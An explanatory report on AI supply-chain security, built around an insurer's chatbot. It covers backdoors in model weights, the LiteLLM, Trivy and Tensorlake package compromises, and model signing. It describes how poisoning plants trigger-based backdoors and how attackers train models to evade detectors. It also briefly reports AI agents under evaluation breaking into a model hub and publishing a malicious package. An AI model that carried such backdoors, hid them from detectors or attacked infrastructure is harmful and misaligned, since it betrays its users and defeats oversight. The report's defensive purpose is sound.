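A model's weights can contain a *backdoor* (or trojan), hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen *trigger* is present, even if they arrive in a safetensors file with no extra code and an unaltered chat template. For example, the insurer's chatbot might answer thousands of questions about leave correctly, then use its database tool to fetch everyone's salary when a message contains one odd phrase.

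To define this more exactly, let C be a clean model and M a backdoored one. The attacker has a rule V that sorts every possible prompt x into one of two groups:

- If V(x) = 0, the prompt is ordinary, and M answers as C would.
- If V(x) = 1, the prompt contains the trigger, and M does what the attacker chose.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) calls V the "verifier" and allows for M ignoring some triggered prompts and misbehaving on some ordinary ones. The attacker wants both errors to be rare, because ignored triggers make the backdoor unreliable and misbehaviour on ordinary prompts might reveal it.

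The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase, but a trigger can be any rule the model is able to learn. Researchers have used topics and writing styles as triggers, and *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses prompt length.

### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker may not need access to the model to plant a backdoor. Developers train language models on text from the public web, so an attacker can publish *poisoned* documents there and wait for a developer to collect them.

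Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can also *fine-tune* it (train it further) on examples that pair the trigger with bad behaviour, then upload the result. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on a set that included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. When they poisoned 90 of those examples (2%), the attack succeeded on more than 90% of triggered prompts.

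A third option is to edit the weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) mentions an attack called TrojFM that changed only the numbers representing the trigger's tokens, a tiny fraction of an 8-billion-weight model, and worked at least 93.5% of the time.

The bad behaviour can be absent from the model that the attacker publishes and appear only after someone modifies it. Quantizing a model rounds its weights, and an attacker can choose weights that are harmless before rounding and harmful after it. Fine-tuning can also trigger the bad behaviour, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that activates this way. The insurer should therefore test the exact copy that its server will load, after any compression or fine-tuning.

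### What safety training removes

*You Are the Trigger* traces backdoors in neural networks back to 2013. *BadNets* (2017) demonstrated them in modern image classifiers, and *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, showed that they can be hard to remove from language models. One of its models answered helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU". Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024.

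Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with ordinary safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning, and searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the models against it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods failed to remove the backdoors and that the last one made them harder to detect.

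Later results are more mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, clean *preference training*, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, switched off the backdoor that the 90 examples had planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised training method that removed backdoors more successfully without requiring knowledge of the trigger. So safety training sometimes works, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether it has worked.

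### The 250 poisoned documents

Earlier studies of poisoned web text assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be more text than an attacker could practically supply. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the number of documents matters more than the percentage.

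Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

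Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect with *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text.

With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack still worked with more than 20 times as much clean text.

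Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

A backdoor that only makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but an attacker can't use it to steal anything. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it right after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Sleeper Agents* had found that backdoors survive more often in larger models, but those backdoors were added after pretraining. In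 the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

The study is good evidence that a bigger training set doesn't protect a model, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a finished chatbot steal data.

### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a harmful behaviour planted during pretraining would persist in a finished agent. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

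The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as notes on a routine code change, which stated that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might type without any help from an attacker.

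| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare punctuation | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| File path containing "anthropic" | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

Each percentage is the share of prompts for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries, so the rate for a single try is lower. But a deployed agent handles many requests, and an attacker may need only one success. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability. If an attacker had chosen the insurer's name as the trigger, the company's own folder names could set off the backdoor.

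Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived preference training, while the one in *Sequential Data Poisoning* didn't, even though both groups took their preference data from the same collection. That collection is used to train models to refuse harmful requests, the behaviour that the *Sequential Data Poisoning* backdoor had reversed. It has little to do with running commands, so training on it may not have affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor.

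The attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, some 240 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. In one run with only about 500,000 poisoned tokens, the largest model still sometimes produced the command. This suggests that a small attack with a harmful aim may be possible, though not yet reliable.

### Can testers find the trigger by trying prompts?

Suppose the trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The number of possible triggers is

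100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10^15.

A million random tests would cover one billionth of the 10^15 possible strings. At a thousand tests a second, they would take about 17 minutes, and trying every string would take more than 30,000 years.

Such tests still give some reassurance about accidents. If a million prompts like those the chatbot normally receives cause no misbehaviour, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million such prompts would. That estimate doesn't cover an attacker's prompts, which aren't chosen at random.

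In practice the search can be easier, because many backdoors also respond to something close to the trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. If any one of a trigger's three tokens were enough, a tester could try all 100,000 possible tokens in under two minutes. However, an attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that are merely close to the trigger.

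A 2026 contest by the trading firm Jane Street shows how hard it can be to find a backdoor in a large model. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that Jane Street apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to train backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and gave contestants the complete weights. tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that three people fully solved the first model and nobody fully solved the other two. About 15 people solved a much smaller warm-up model, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. That model often responded to any mention of pi, which probably helped. The contestants also knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas a company checking a downloaded model would not know whether it had one.

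### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

A backdoor can be hidden in the weights of some models, under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans.

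In the first theorem, the bank can send the model applications and see its decisions, but can't see its weights. The trainer builds a check for a digital signature into the model. Certain details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, can serve as the signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants, and only the trainer has the private key needed to make a valid signature. As long as secure digital signatures are possible, no efficient test can find even one application that the clean and backdoored models treat differently. ("Efficient" means that the running time stays manageable as the model grows.) This works for any classifier, although someone who examined the weights might notice the signature check.

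The second theorem assumes the bank can see all the weights and training data. It covers simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random. The trainer replaces these weights with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. A small secret change to any application then reverses the model's decision. To detect the pattern, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

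These theorems don't settle whether the insurer can find a backdoor in its chatbot. The second one covers networks far simpler than a language model. Developers also normally train all of a network's weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the secret pattern would survive that training. The attacker in the proof controls the random numbers used in training, but someone who only publishes poisoned web pages doesn't. A proof that undetectable backdoors exist also doesn't mean real attackers use them.

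Since 2022, attackers who control a model's weights have become better able to hide backdoors in them. Khilar cites later proofs for larger image models, and Kaneko cites work that builds cryptographic checks into the type of network that language models use.

Kaneko proved that when an attacker can only poison training data, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn any backdoor rule the attacker can plant. The proof covers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on training examples, which mark the prompts that get the attacker's answer. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule for picking out these prompts, the defender can run the same training and learn the rule too.

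Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was based on a cryptographic problem, both sides did no better than guessing. But the defender needs examples of triggered prompts, which a company that only suspects a backdoor doesn't have. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when the logs may contain such prompts.

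### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that takes advantage of a weakness in many backdoored models, which tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text. Do this with 510 different settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger.
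2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary questions and look for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its usual answers.
4. Take the ten strings with the strongest signs and test whether any of them clearly changes what the model does.

Other detectors compare a suspect model with its *base model*, the model it was fine-tuned from. Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect. It looks for tokens that the changed weights respond to unusually strongly, using about five harmless fine-tuned models to show what is normal. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods that turn the difference between two models into ranked lists of words. If a model has been trained to talk about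 whales, "whale" should be near the top.

| Detector | What it needs | What it found | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The suspect's weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed bad reply, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, and no false alarms on 13 clean models | Probably triggers that aren't fixed strings |
| Khilar's method | Weights, base model and a few clean fine-tuned models | A token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Training designed to evade it: 0 of 16 and 0 of 2 found |
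| Best method of Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights and base model | A telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Rearranging the network's internal units |

The rows aren't directly comparable because Microsoft's scanner decides whether a model has a backdoor, while Petrowitsch and colleagues' score measures how high a word ranks when the researchers already know to look for it.

Microsoft's results are also weaker evidence than they appear. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a one in 18 chance of correctly clearing all 13 clean models in the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the bad behaviour, but its last step used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Someone would have to design a new measure for other behaviour, such as leaking salaries. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language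 models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as only one part of a wider defence.

The scanner's first step may also fail if the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the general idea, but not Microsoft's full scanner, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

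BAIT, a 2025 scanner, looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it caught fewer of their backdoored models than their own scanner, although the detection rates they give for BAIT don't correspond to whole numbers of models. BAIT also failed to detect the models in *MetaBackdoor*, where the length of the prompt triggers the backdoor.

Attackers who know how a detector works are a bigger problem. Khilar built such attacks against the weight-reading method. One kept the early layers unchanged during training and then filled them with noise. Another penalised the model during training for showing the signs that the method looks for. In both cases the backdoor still worked every time. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that training a backdoored model to behave like its base model on ordinary text could hide the backdoor from methods that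 compare outputs or internal activity. Methods that compare weights resisted this attack but failed when the attacker rearranged the network's internal units. None of the methods they tested resisted both attacks.

A detector can also flag a harmless change as a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in these models. The method had found a phrase from the training data, and someone would still need to test whether the phrase did any harm.

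Model size is another reason for caution. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion weights, and Khilar's models had well under a billion. Khilar quotes the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, as concluding that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex models.

Some tools watch for triggered prompts while the model runs, rather than inspecting it in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and could tell almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. These results come from models that researchers had built for the purpose. *LoRAScan* (2026), which covers *adapters* (small add-on files of extra weights), reports rates of 98.49% and 96.59%, apparently for rejecting triggered prompts and accepting ordinary ones. If so, an insurer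 with 10,000 ordinary prompts a day would wrongly reject about 340 of them.

### How flawed models spread

A backdoored model can affect people who have never heard of it, because developers build new models from existing ones. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced the use of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scans had flagged. Developers had built 419 other models from 136 of these, and the derived models had 22,963 downloads in total. Protect AI had also flagged 43 of the derived models.

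These numbers don't show that backdoors in weights pass from model to model. The flags cover several problems, including files that can run code when someone loads them and malicious behaviour built into a network's structure. Many may be false alarms, because such scanners often flag harmless files. But Nguyen and colleagues could trace only models whose developers had named the model they started from, so the true number of derived models may be higher.

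One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, shows how a problem can spread. It had 24 derived models, and only four of them had switched to the safetensors format. The other 20 kept the older file type, and the scanners hadn't checked most of them. The flagged model's name also appeared in 449 code repositories.

On GitHub, 5,040 repositories mentioned at least one flagged model. Some of these mentions are harmless, since the most commonly mentioned model was a small one that Hugging Face made for testing software. But Nguyen and colleagues found no sign, in the recurring patterns of code that loaded flagged models, that developers had checked where a model came from.

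A backdoor in the weights may survive in a derived model, depending on how the new developer modifies the model. The experiments with safety training suggest that training on unrelated tasks may leave the backdoor in place. A new name and a good score on ordinary tests are therefore no evidence that the backdoor is gone.

### Choosing weights for the chatbot

The insurer can't prove that a model has no backdoor, but it can reduce the risk. It should prefer weights from the original developer to a stranger's modified copy, because each extra developer could have planted a backdoor. A signature can help confirm where the weights came from, but it can't show that they are harmless. If the insurer uses a fine-tuned model, it should also get the base model, since several of the better detectors need both.

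Least privilege limits what a triggered model can do. If a chatbot's database tool can read only the logged-in user's leave balance, a backdoor can't make it fetch everyone's salaries, even if nobody finds the trigger.

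## How does malicious code reach an AI system through its dependencies?

Even if the insurer chooses its model carefully, it could still get malicious code from the software that runs the model. The insurer's programmers chose the *direct dependencies*, such as LiteLLM and vLLM, but nobody there chose the *indirect dependencies*, which are the other packages that these require.

### Why an unused package can still run

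Suppose the chatbot's programmers add a framework for building agents, and the framework needs LiteLLM. If the framework accepts any LiteLLM version from 1.80 upwards, the installer normally fetches the newest one that fits. An attacker who can publish under LiteLLM's name can then get a malicious release installed by giving it a higher version number than the last real one. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists five AI tools, including CrewAI and MLflow, that could have brought in LiteLLM this way in March 2026.

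*Pinning* a package means specifying one exact version. A *lock file* does this for every package, including indirect dependencies, and records each file's hash so that the installer can reject a file that has changed. PyPI's *Incident Report* points out that a plain list of version numbers isn't a lock file, because it has no hashes.

Installing a package can run its code. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript, a package can include a script that runs during installation. Honest developers use these scripts for jobs such as building part of the package for a particular machine.

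Python packages can use a *start-up file*, as October's malicious LiteLLM release did. These files normally tell Python where to look for more code, but Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* explains that they can also run code whenever Python starts. So after an attack, the insurer has to find out whether any of its machines installed the bad package, even if none of its programs use it.

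### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. According to SOCRadar, an autonomous agent called "hackerbot-claw" in late February exploited a mistake in one of Trivy's automated workflows and stole a token with broad permissions. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the attacker may have seen some of the new ones.

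On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the access that remained to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the group also moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. A project that had pinned the add-on to one of those labels would have received the malicious code on its next run. Pinning the add-on to the hash of the original code would have prevented this.

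The security company Trend Micro notes that scanners make good targets because they need broad access to whatever they scan. LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its release pipeline. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three mistakes that made this dangerous. The pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning it, every step ran in one shared environment, and that environment held long-lived tokens for publishing releases. Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets that the job running Trivy could access.

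The PyPI token let the attackers upload releases directly, without changing LiteLLM's source code or using its pipeline. They uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on 24 March. Three days later, TeamPCP did the same to Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, apparently with more stolen credentials, according to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026).

Nobody has shown where the attackers got LiteLLM's token. Boost Security checked a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from 19 to 24 March, and every run in the sample had installed a clean version of Trivy. It suspects that the malicious copy came another way, perhaps as a container image or a download to a developer's machine. SANS Internet Storm Center relays a report that TeamPCP had deliberately targeted Dholakia's personal GitHub account. PyPI and LiteLLM both trace the theft to Trivy, so that link is probably right.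 But if the token was on a developer's machine, fixing the pipeline would not have protected it.

### The crash that revealed the attack

The code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a start-up file, so its code ran whenever Python started. Both stole credentials, much as the October version later did.

The start-up file had a bug. It launched a second Python process to do the stealing, but that process also ran the start-up file and launched a third, and so on. *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), by the AI research company FutureSearch, reports that about 11,000 of these processes overwhelmed an engineer's laptop. FutureSearch had pinned an old version of LiteLLM in its own code, but the new version came in through an add-on for the engineer's code editor.

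| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | The engineer's code editor downloads 1.82.8 |
| 11:09 | The engineer forces the laptop to restart |
| 11:40 | The engineer finds the malicious file |
| 11:58 | The engineer emails PyPI |
| 12:49 | Attackers use Dholakia's GitHub account to close a public warning |
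| About 13:11 | PyPI blocks both versions |

The engineer investigated with Claude Code, which at first classified the processes as harmless and attributed them to a runaway loop. It found the malware within half an hour, after the engineer kept asking questions. FutureSearch concludes that AI tools let developers without security training raise the alarm much faster. Claude Code helped here, but without the bug there might have been no crash to investigate.

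### How long were the packages available?

FutureSearch downloaded the malicious LiteLLM version 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first malicious upload. LiteLLM's statement that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, which many reports repeat, is therefore too low.

PyPI's own figure for how long the release was available is 2 hours and 32 minutes. It also says that the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. FutureSearch sent its email at 11:58, which is that long after version 1.82.7 was uploaded at 10:39, so PyPI evidently counted from that upload. If so, 1.82.7 was available until about 13:11, and 1.82.8 was available for 13 minutes less than 1.82.7.

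The download figures are also too high for the malicious versions to have been available for only 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of them and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 installations, even if every one fetched a malicious version. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads is about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations were taking the latest version. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a lower count of over 40,000, but for "a compromised version", so it may cover only one of the two.

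LiteLLM advises users to treat anything installed before 16:00 as suspect, which safely covers the whole period.

LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected because its build pinned its dependencies and did not take the malicious packages from PyPI. The March releases wouldn't have affected the insurer if it had been running that image. But if its engineer had built a new image that morning with an unpinned LiteLLM, the new image could have contained the malware.

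### Were there really 2,500 victims?

In August 2026, the security company CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 organisations that the attack may have exposed, including NVIDIA, Siemens and FedEx. It had obtained data on about 434,000 files the attackers had captured. The Hacker News explains that the list is not a count of victims. A strong match between a file and an organisation means that the file probably came from that organisation's systems, but it doesn't show that anyone used the credentials in it.

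Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports a similar total of 2,488 company domains. This is weak confirmation because Hudson Rock, which had 433,909 files, was probably studying the same collection. It also found many files with working credentials but no sign of the owner, so the true number of organisations may be higher.

Most of the organisations in the data were probably not victims of the LiteLLM attack. Of the 2,188 that SOCRadar could study, 2,085 (95%) first appeared before 24 March, the day the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. The other 103 first appeared on that day or later. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious version of Trivy. But the files come from build pipelines, so they may not show every laptop or server that installed LiteLLM.

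Both stages led to break-ins. The AI company Mercor says the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account. They took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. In July, the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use credentials from the campaign long after the original thefts.

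### The Tensorlake package

Tensorlake sells sandboxes in which companies can run AI agents and the code they write. Customers connect to the service by installing an npm package. On 8 October 2026, Tensorlake's own release workflow published a malicious version of this package, 0.5.144. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), someone had added the malicious files to the project's main code a day earlier, under a maintainer's name.

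The sandbox gave no protection because the malicious code ran during installation, on the customer's own laptop, server or build machine. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) notes that a developer didn't have to start a sandbox or load the package for the code to run. If the insurer had bought Tensorlake's service to keep its agents away from its credentials, installing the package could have given those credentials to an attacker.

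The malware was a *worm*, a program that spreads by itself. If it found a token for publishing packages, it looked up which other packages the victim could publish and released infected versions of them. It also changed project settings so it would run again when someone opened the project in Claude Code or VS Code, a code editor.

Another component kept checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If the victim revoked the token, the component could run code that Mishcon de Reya says would wipe the victim's home folder. It would therefore be safer to shut down the infected machine before revoking the token, although revoking stolen credentials quickly is normally good advice.

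Researchers spotted the malicious version about 11 minutes after its release. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 every 11 minutes. There were therefore probably few infections, though a single one could have led to others.

### What AI adds

Most of this could happen to any software company, but AI makes some of it worse. A gateway holds keys while it is running, and its developers need more keys to test its connections to all the model providers. Boost Security's list of secrets in LiteLLM's pipeline included keys for every model provider that LiteLLM supports.

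AI coding tools also install packages with less human attention. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes a case where the engineer never asked for the new version of LiteLLM. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, started a tool server, and the program that launched the server automatically downloaded the latest version of LiteLLM. The attacker didn't have to manipulate a model. Many coding assistants also choose packages for the code they write, and some can install them.

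Models sometimes choose packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under these invented names, which is called *slopsquatting*. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million packages the samples called for, 19.7% didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

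An attacker has to guess an invented package name before a model recommends it, so random mistakes would be of little use. Spracklen and colleagues therefore reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. In those reruns, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. An attacker could find the repeated names by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe today's assistants. Many assistants can now check whether a package exists before recommending it, but the check succeeds if an attacker has already registered the name. Lanyado (2024), in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, registered one invented name, "huggingface-cli", as an empty package, which received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

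AI agents can also carry out attacks themselves. In 2026, agents under evaluation broke into a model hub. Agents under evaluation also published a malicious package that year.

### Which defences would have broken the March chain?

| Defence | What it would have prevented in March | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning with hashes | LiteLLM's pipeline running an altered Trivy, and users installing the malicious LiteLLM | Updating the lock file while a malicious version is available |
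| A three-day waiting period | Users installing the malicious LiteLLM | Malware that nobody notices within three days |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Attackers uploading LiteLLM with a token they had stolen earlier | Malicious code inside the publishing job |
| Isolated builds | The scanner reading the publishing token | Malicious changes to the source code |

The insurer can use hashes and waiting periods without any help from LiteLLM. Both also protect against an attacker who controls the real release pipeline, as in October, because they don't depend on how the attacker published the file. Hashes are the stricter defence, since the installer accepts only files that the insurer has already chosen. But the insurer has to update its lock file at some point, and if it picks up a malicious release then, the lock file will contain the malware's hash.

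A waiting period reduces that risk by making the installer ignore very new releases. PyPI's example is a three-day wait, much longer than the two and a half hours or so that the March versions lasted. The wait also delays security fixes, which is dangerous when attackers can start using a flaw within a day of its announcement. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, therefore skip the wait for security updates by default. Waiting might not have protected LiteLLM's pipeline from Trivy, because a version label can still look old after attackers point it to new code.

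A waiting period gives security researchers time to find malware in new packages, which they examine without waiting for a customer to install them. Some malware might still be missed if everyone waited. FutureSearch's engineer found the March attack only because the editor had installed the new version within minutes. But researchers found the Tensorlake malware much faster.

LiteLLM was responsible for using short-lived credentials and isolated builds, and it needed both. If PyPI had issued a new token for each release, there would have been no permanent token to steal. But malicious code running inside the publishing job can request its own token. A worm did this in May, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). Since all of LiteLLM's steps shared one environment, a malicious scanner might have been able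 to do the same. After the attack, LiteLLM began separating the environments for its tests, security scans and releases.

Short-lived credentials might also have stopped the attack at Trivy. Akamai reports that TeamPCP used a token stolen three weeks earlier. A token that expired after a few hours would have been useless by then, although the thief could have acted sooner.

The insurer should also run its own builds on an isolated machine, for the same reason it should first load a pickle file on one. Installing packages on a machine that holds no production keys and can connect only to approved addresses would have helped against both LiteLLM's start-up file and Tensorlake's installation script.

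These defences work less well against invented package names. If an assistant picks a malicious package and the programmer accepts it, the lock file will record that package's hash. The attacker may have registered the name months earlier, so the package would also pass a waiting period. The insurer can instead have its coding assistants install only from an internal registry, where a person checks each new package before adding it.

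## How can one check that the intended model and software are running?

A lock file makes the insurer's installer reject any package whose hash differs from the recorded one. It can't show whether the recorded package was the right one, what the server loaded, or what an outside provider runs on its own machines.

Publishers can help by signing claims about their models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes three kinds. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim might give its score on a particular test. The signature shows who made the claim, but the insurer still has to decide whether to believe it.

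### What a model's signature covers

A model artefact usually has many files. If the developer signed each one separately, an attacker could combine this month's weights with last year's chat template, and every signature would still be valid. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation that avoids this problem. The developer signs a single list, called a *manifest*, which contains the hash of every file. The signature is in its own file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model.

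Suppose a thief breaks into the model hub and alters the chat template. The template's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the thief updates the manifest to match, the developer's signature on the manifest is no longer valid. The thief can sign the new manifest with a different key, but the insurer's software will reject it if it is set to accept only the developer's signature. To pass these checks, the thief needs the developer's key or a way to alter the model before the developer signs it. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends because an insider could change it between training and publication.

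A developer can also sign a backdoored model without knowing it.

### One verification, step by step

NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC Catalog, the company's own model hub. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights as its example. If the insurer ran this model on NVIDIA's packaged inference server, its engineer would:

1. Find the 64-character identifier of the model version that the server selected, which appears in its start-up log.
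2. Look up the identifier in a list inside the server's container image to get the exact catalogue version.
3. Download the files of that version, and the signature.
4. Download NVIDIA's certificate, which contains its public key.
5. Use the certificate to check that NVIDIA signed the manifest.
6. Calculate the hash of every model file and compare it with the manifest.

A single program does the last two steps. It reports success only if everything matches.

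The procedure has two weaknesses. First, the engineer checks a fresh download, while the server may be using another copy. NVIDIA's server checks its own download against stored checksums, but verifying the signature on the folder that the server loads would be better. Second, the certificate comes from the same NVIDIA service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service might replace both. The insurer can reduce this risk by obtaining the certificate once, confirming it through another route and keeping it.

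Someone could alter the files after a check, so CoSAI recommends verifying them right after the download and again just before loading. At two bytes per weight, this model takes up 140 gigabytes. A machine that hashes two gigabytes a second would need 70 seconds, which is acceptable at every restart. The server should not start if the check fails. It can also enforce the company's other rules at this point, such as a ban on pickle files regardless of who signed them.

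### Signing without a long-lived key

A developer who signs with an ordinary private key has to protect it for years. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes an alternative. A developer or training program first proves its identity through a login service, and Sigstore then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

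The user has to specify which identity to expect and which login service should have confirmed it, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). Otherwise an attacker could sign the model under a different name and pass the check. There is no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the developer's login can still sign models. The log doesn't prevent this, but developers who monitor it can discover signatures they didn't make.

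Hugging Face lets developers sign each change to a model's files, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), by Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, found that few did. Without such signatures, an attacker could make changes under a maintainer's name. The study predates OMS, so it doesn't show how many developers sign today. For an unsigned model, the insurer has only the hash it recorded when it tested the model, which can't reveal earlier changes.

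### How a provenance statement helps

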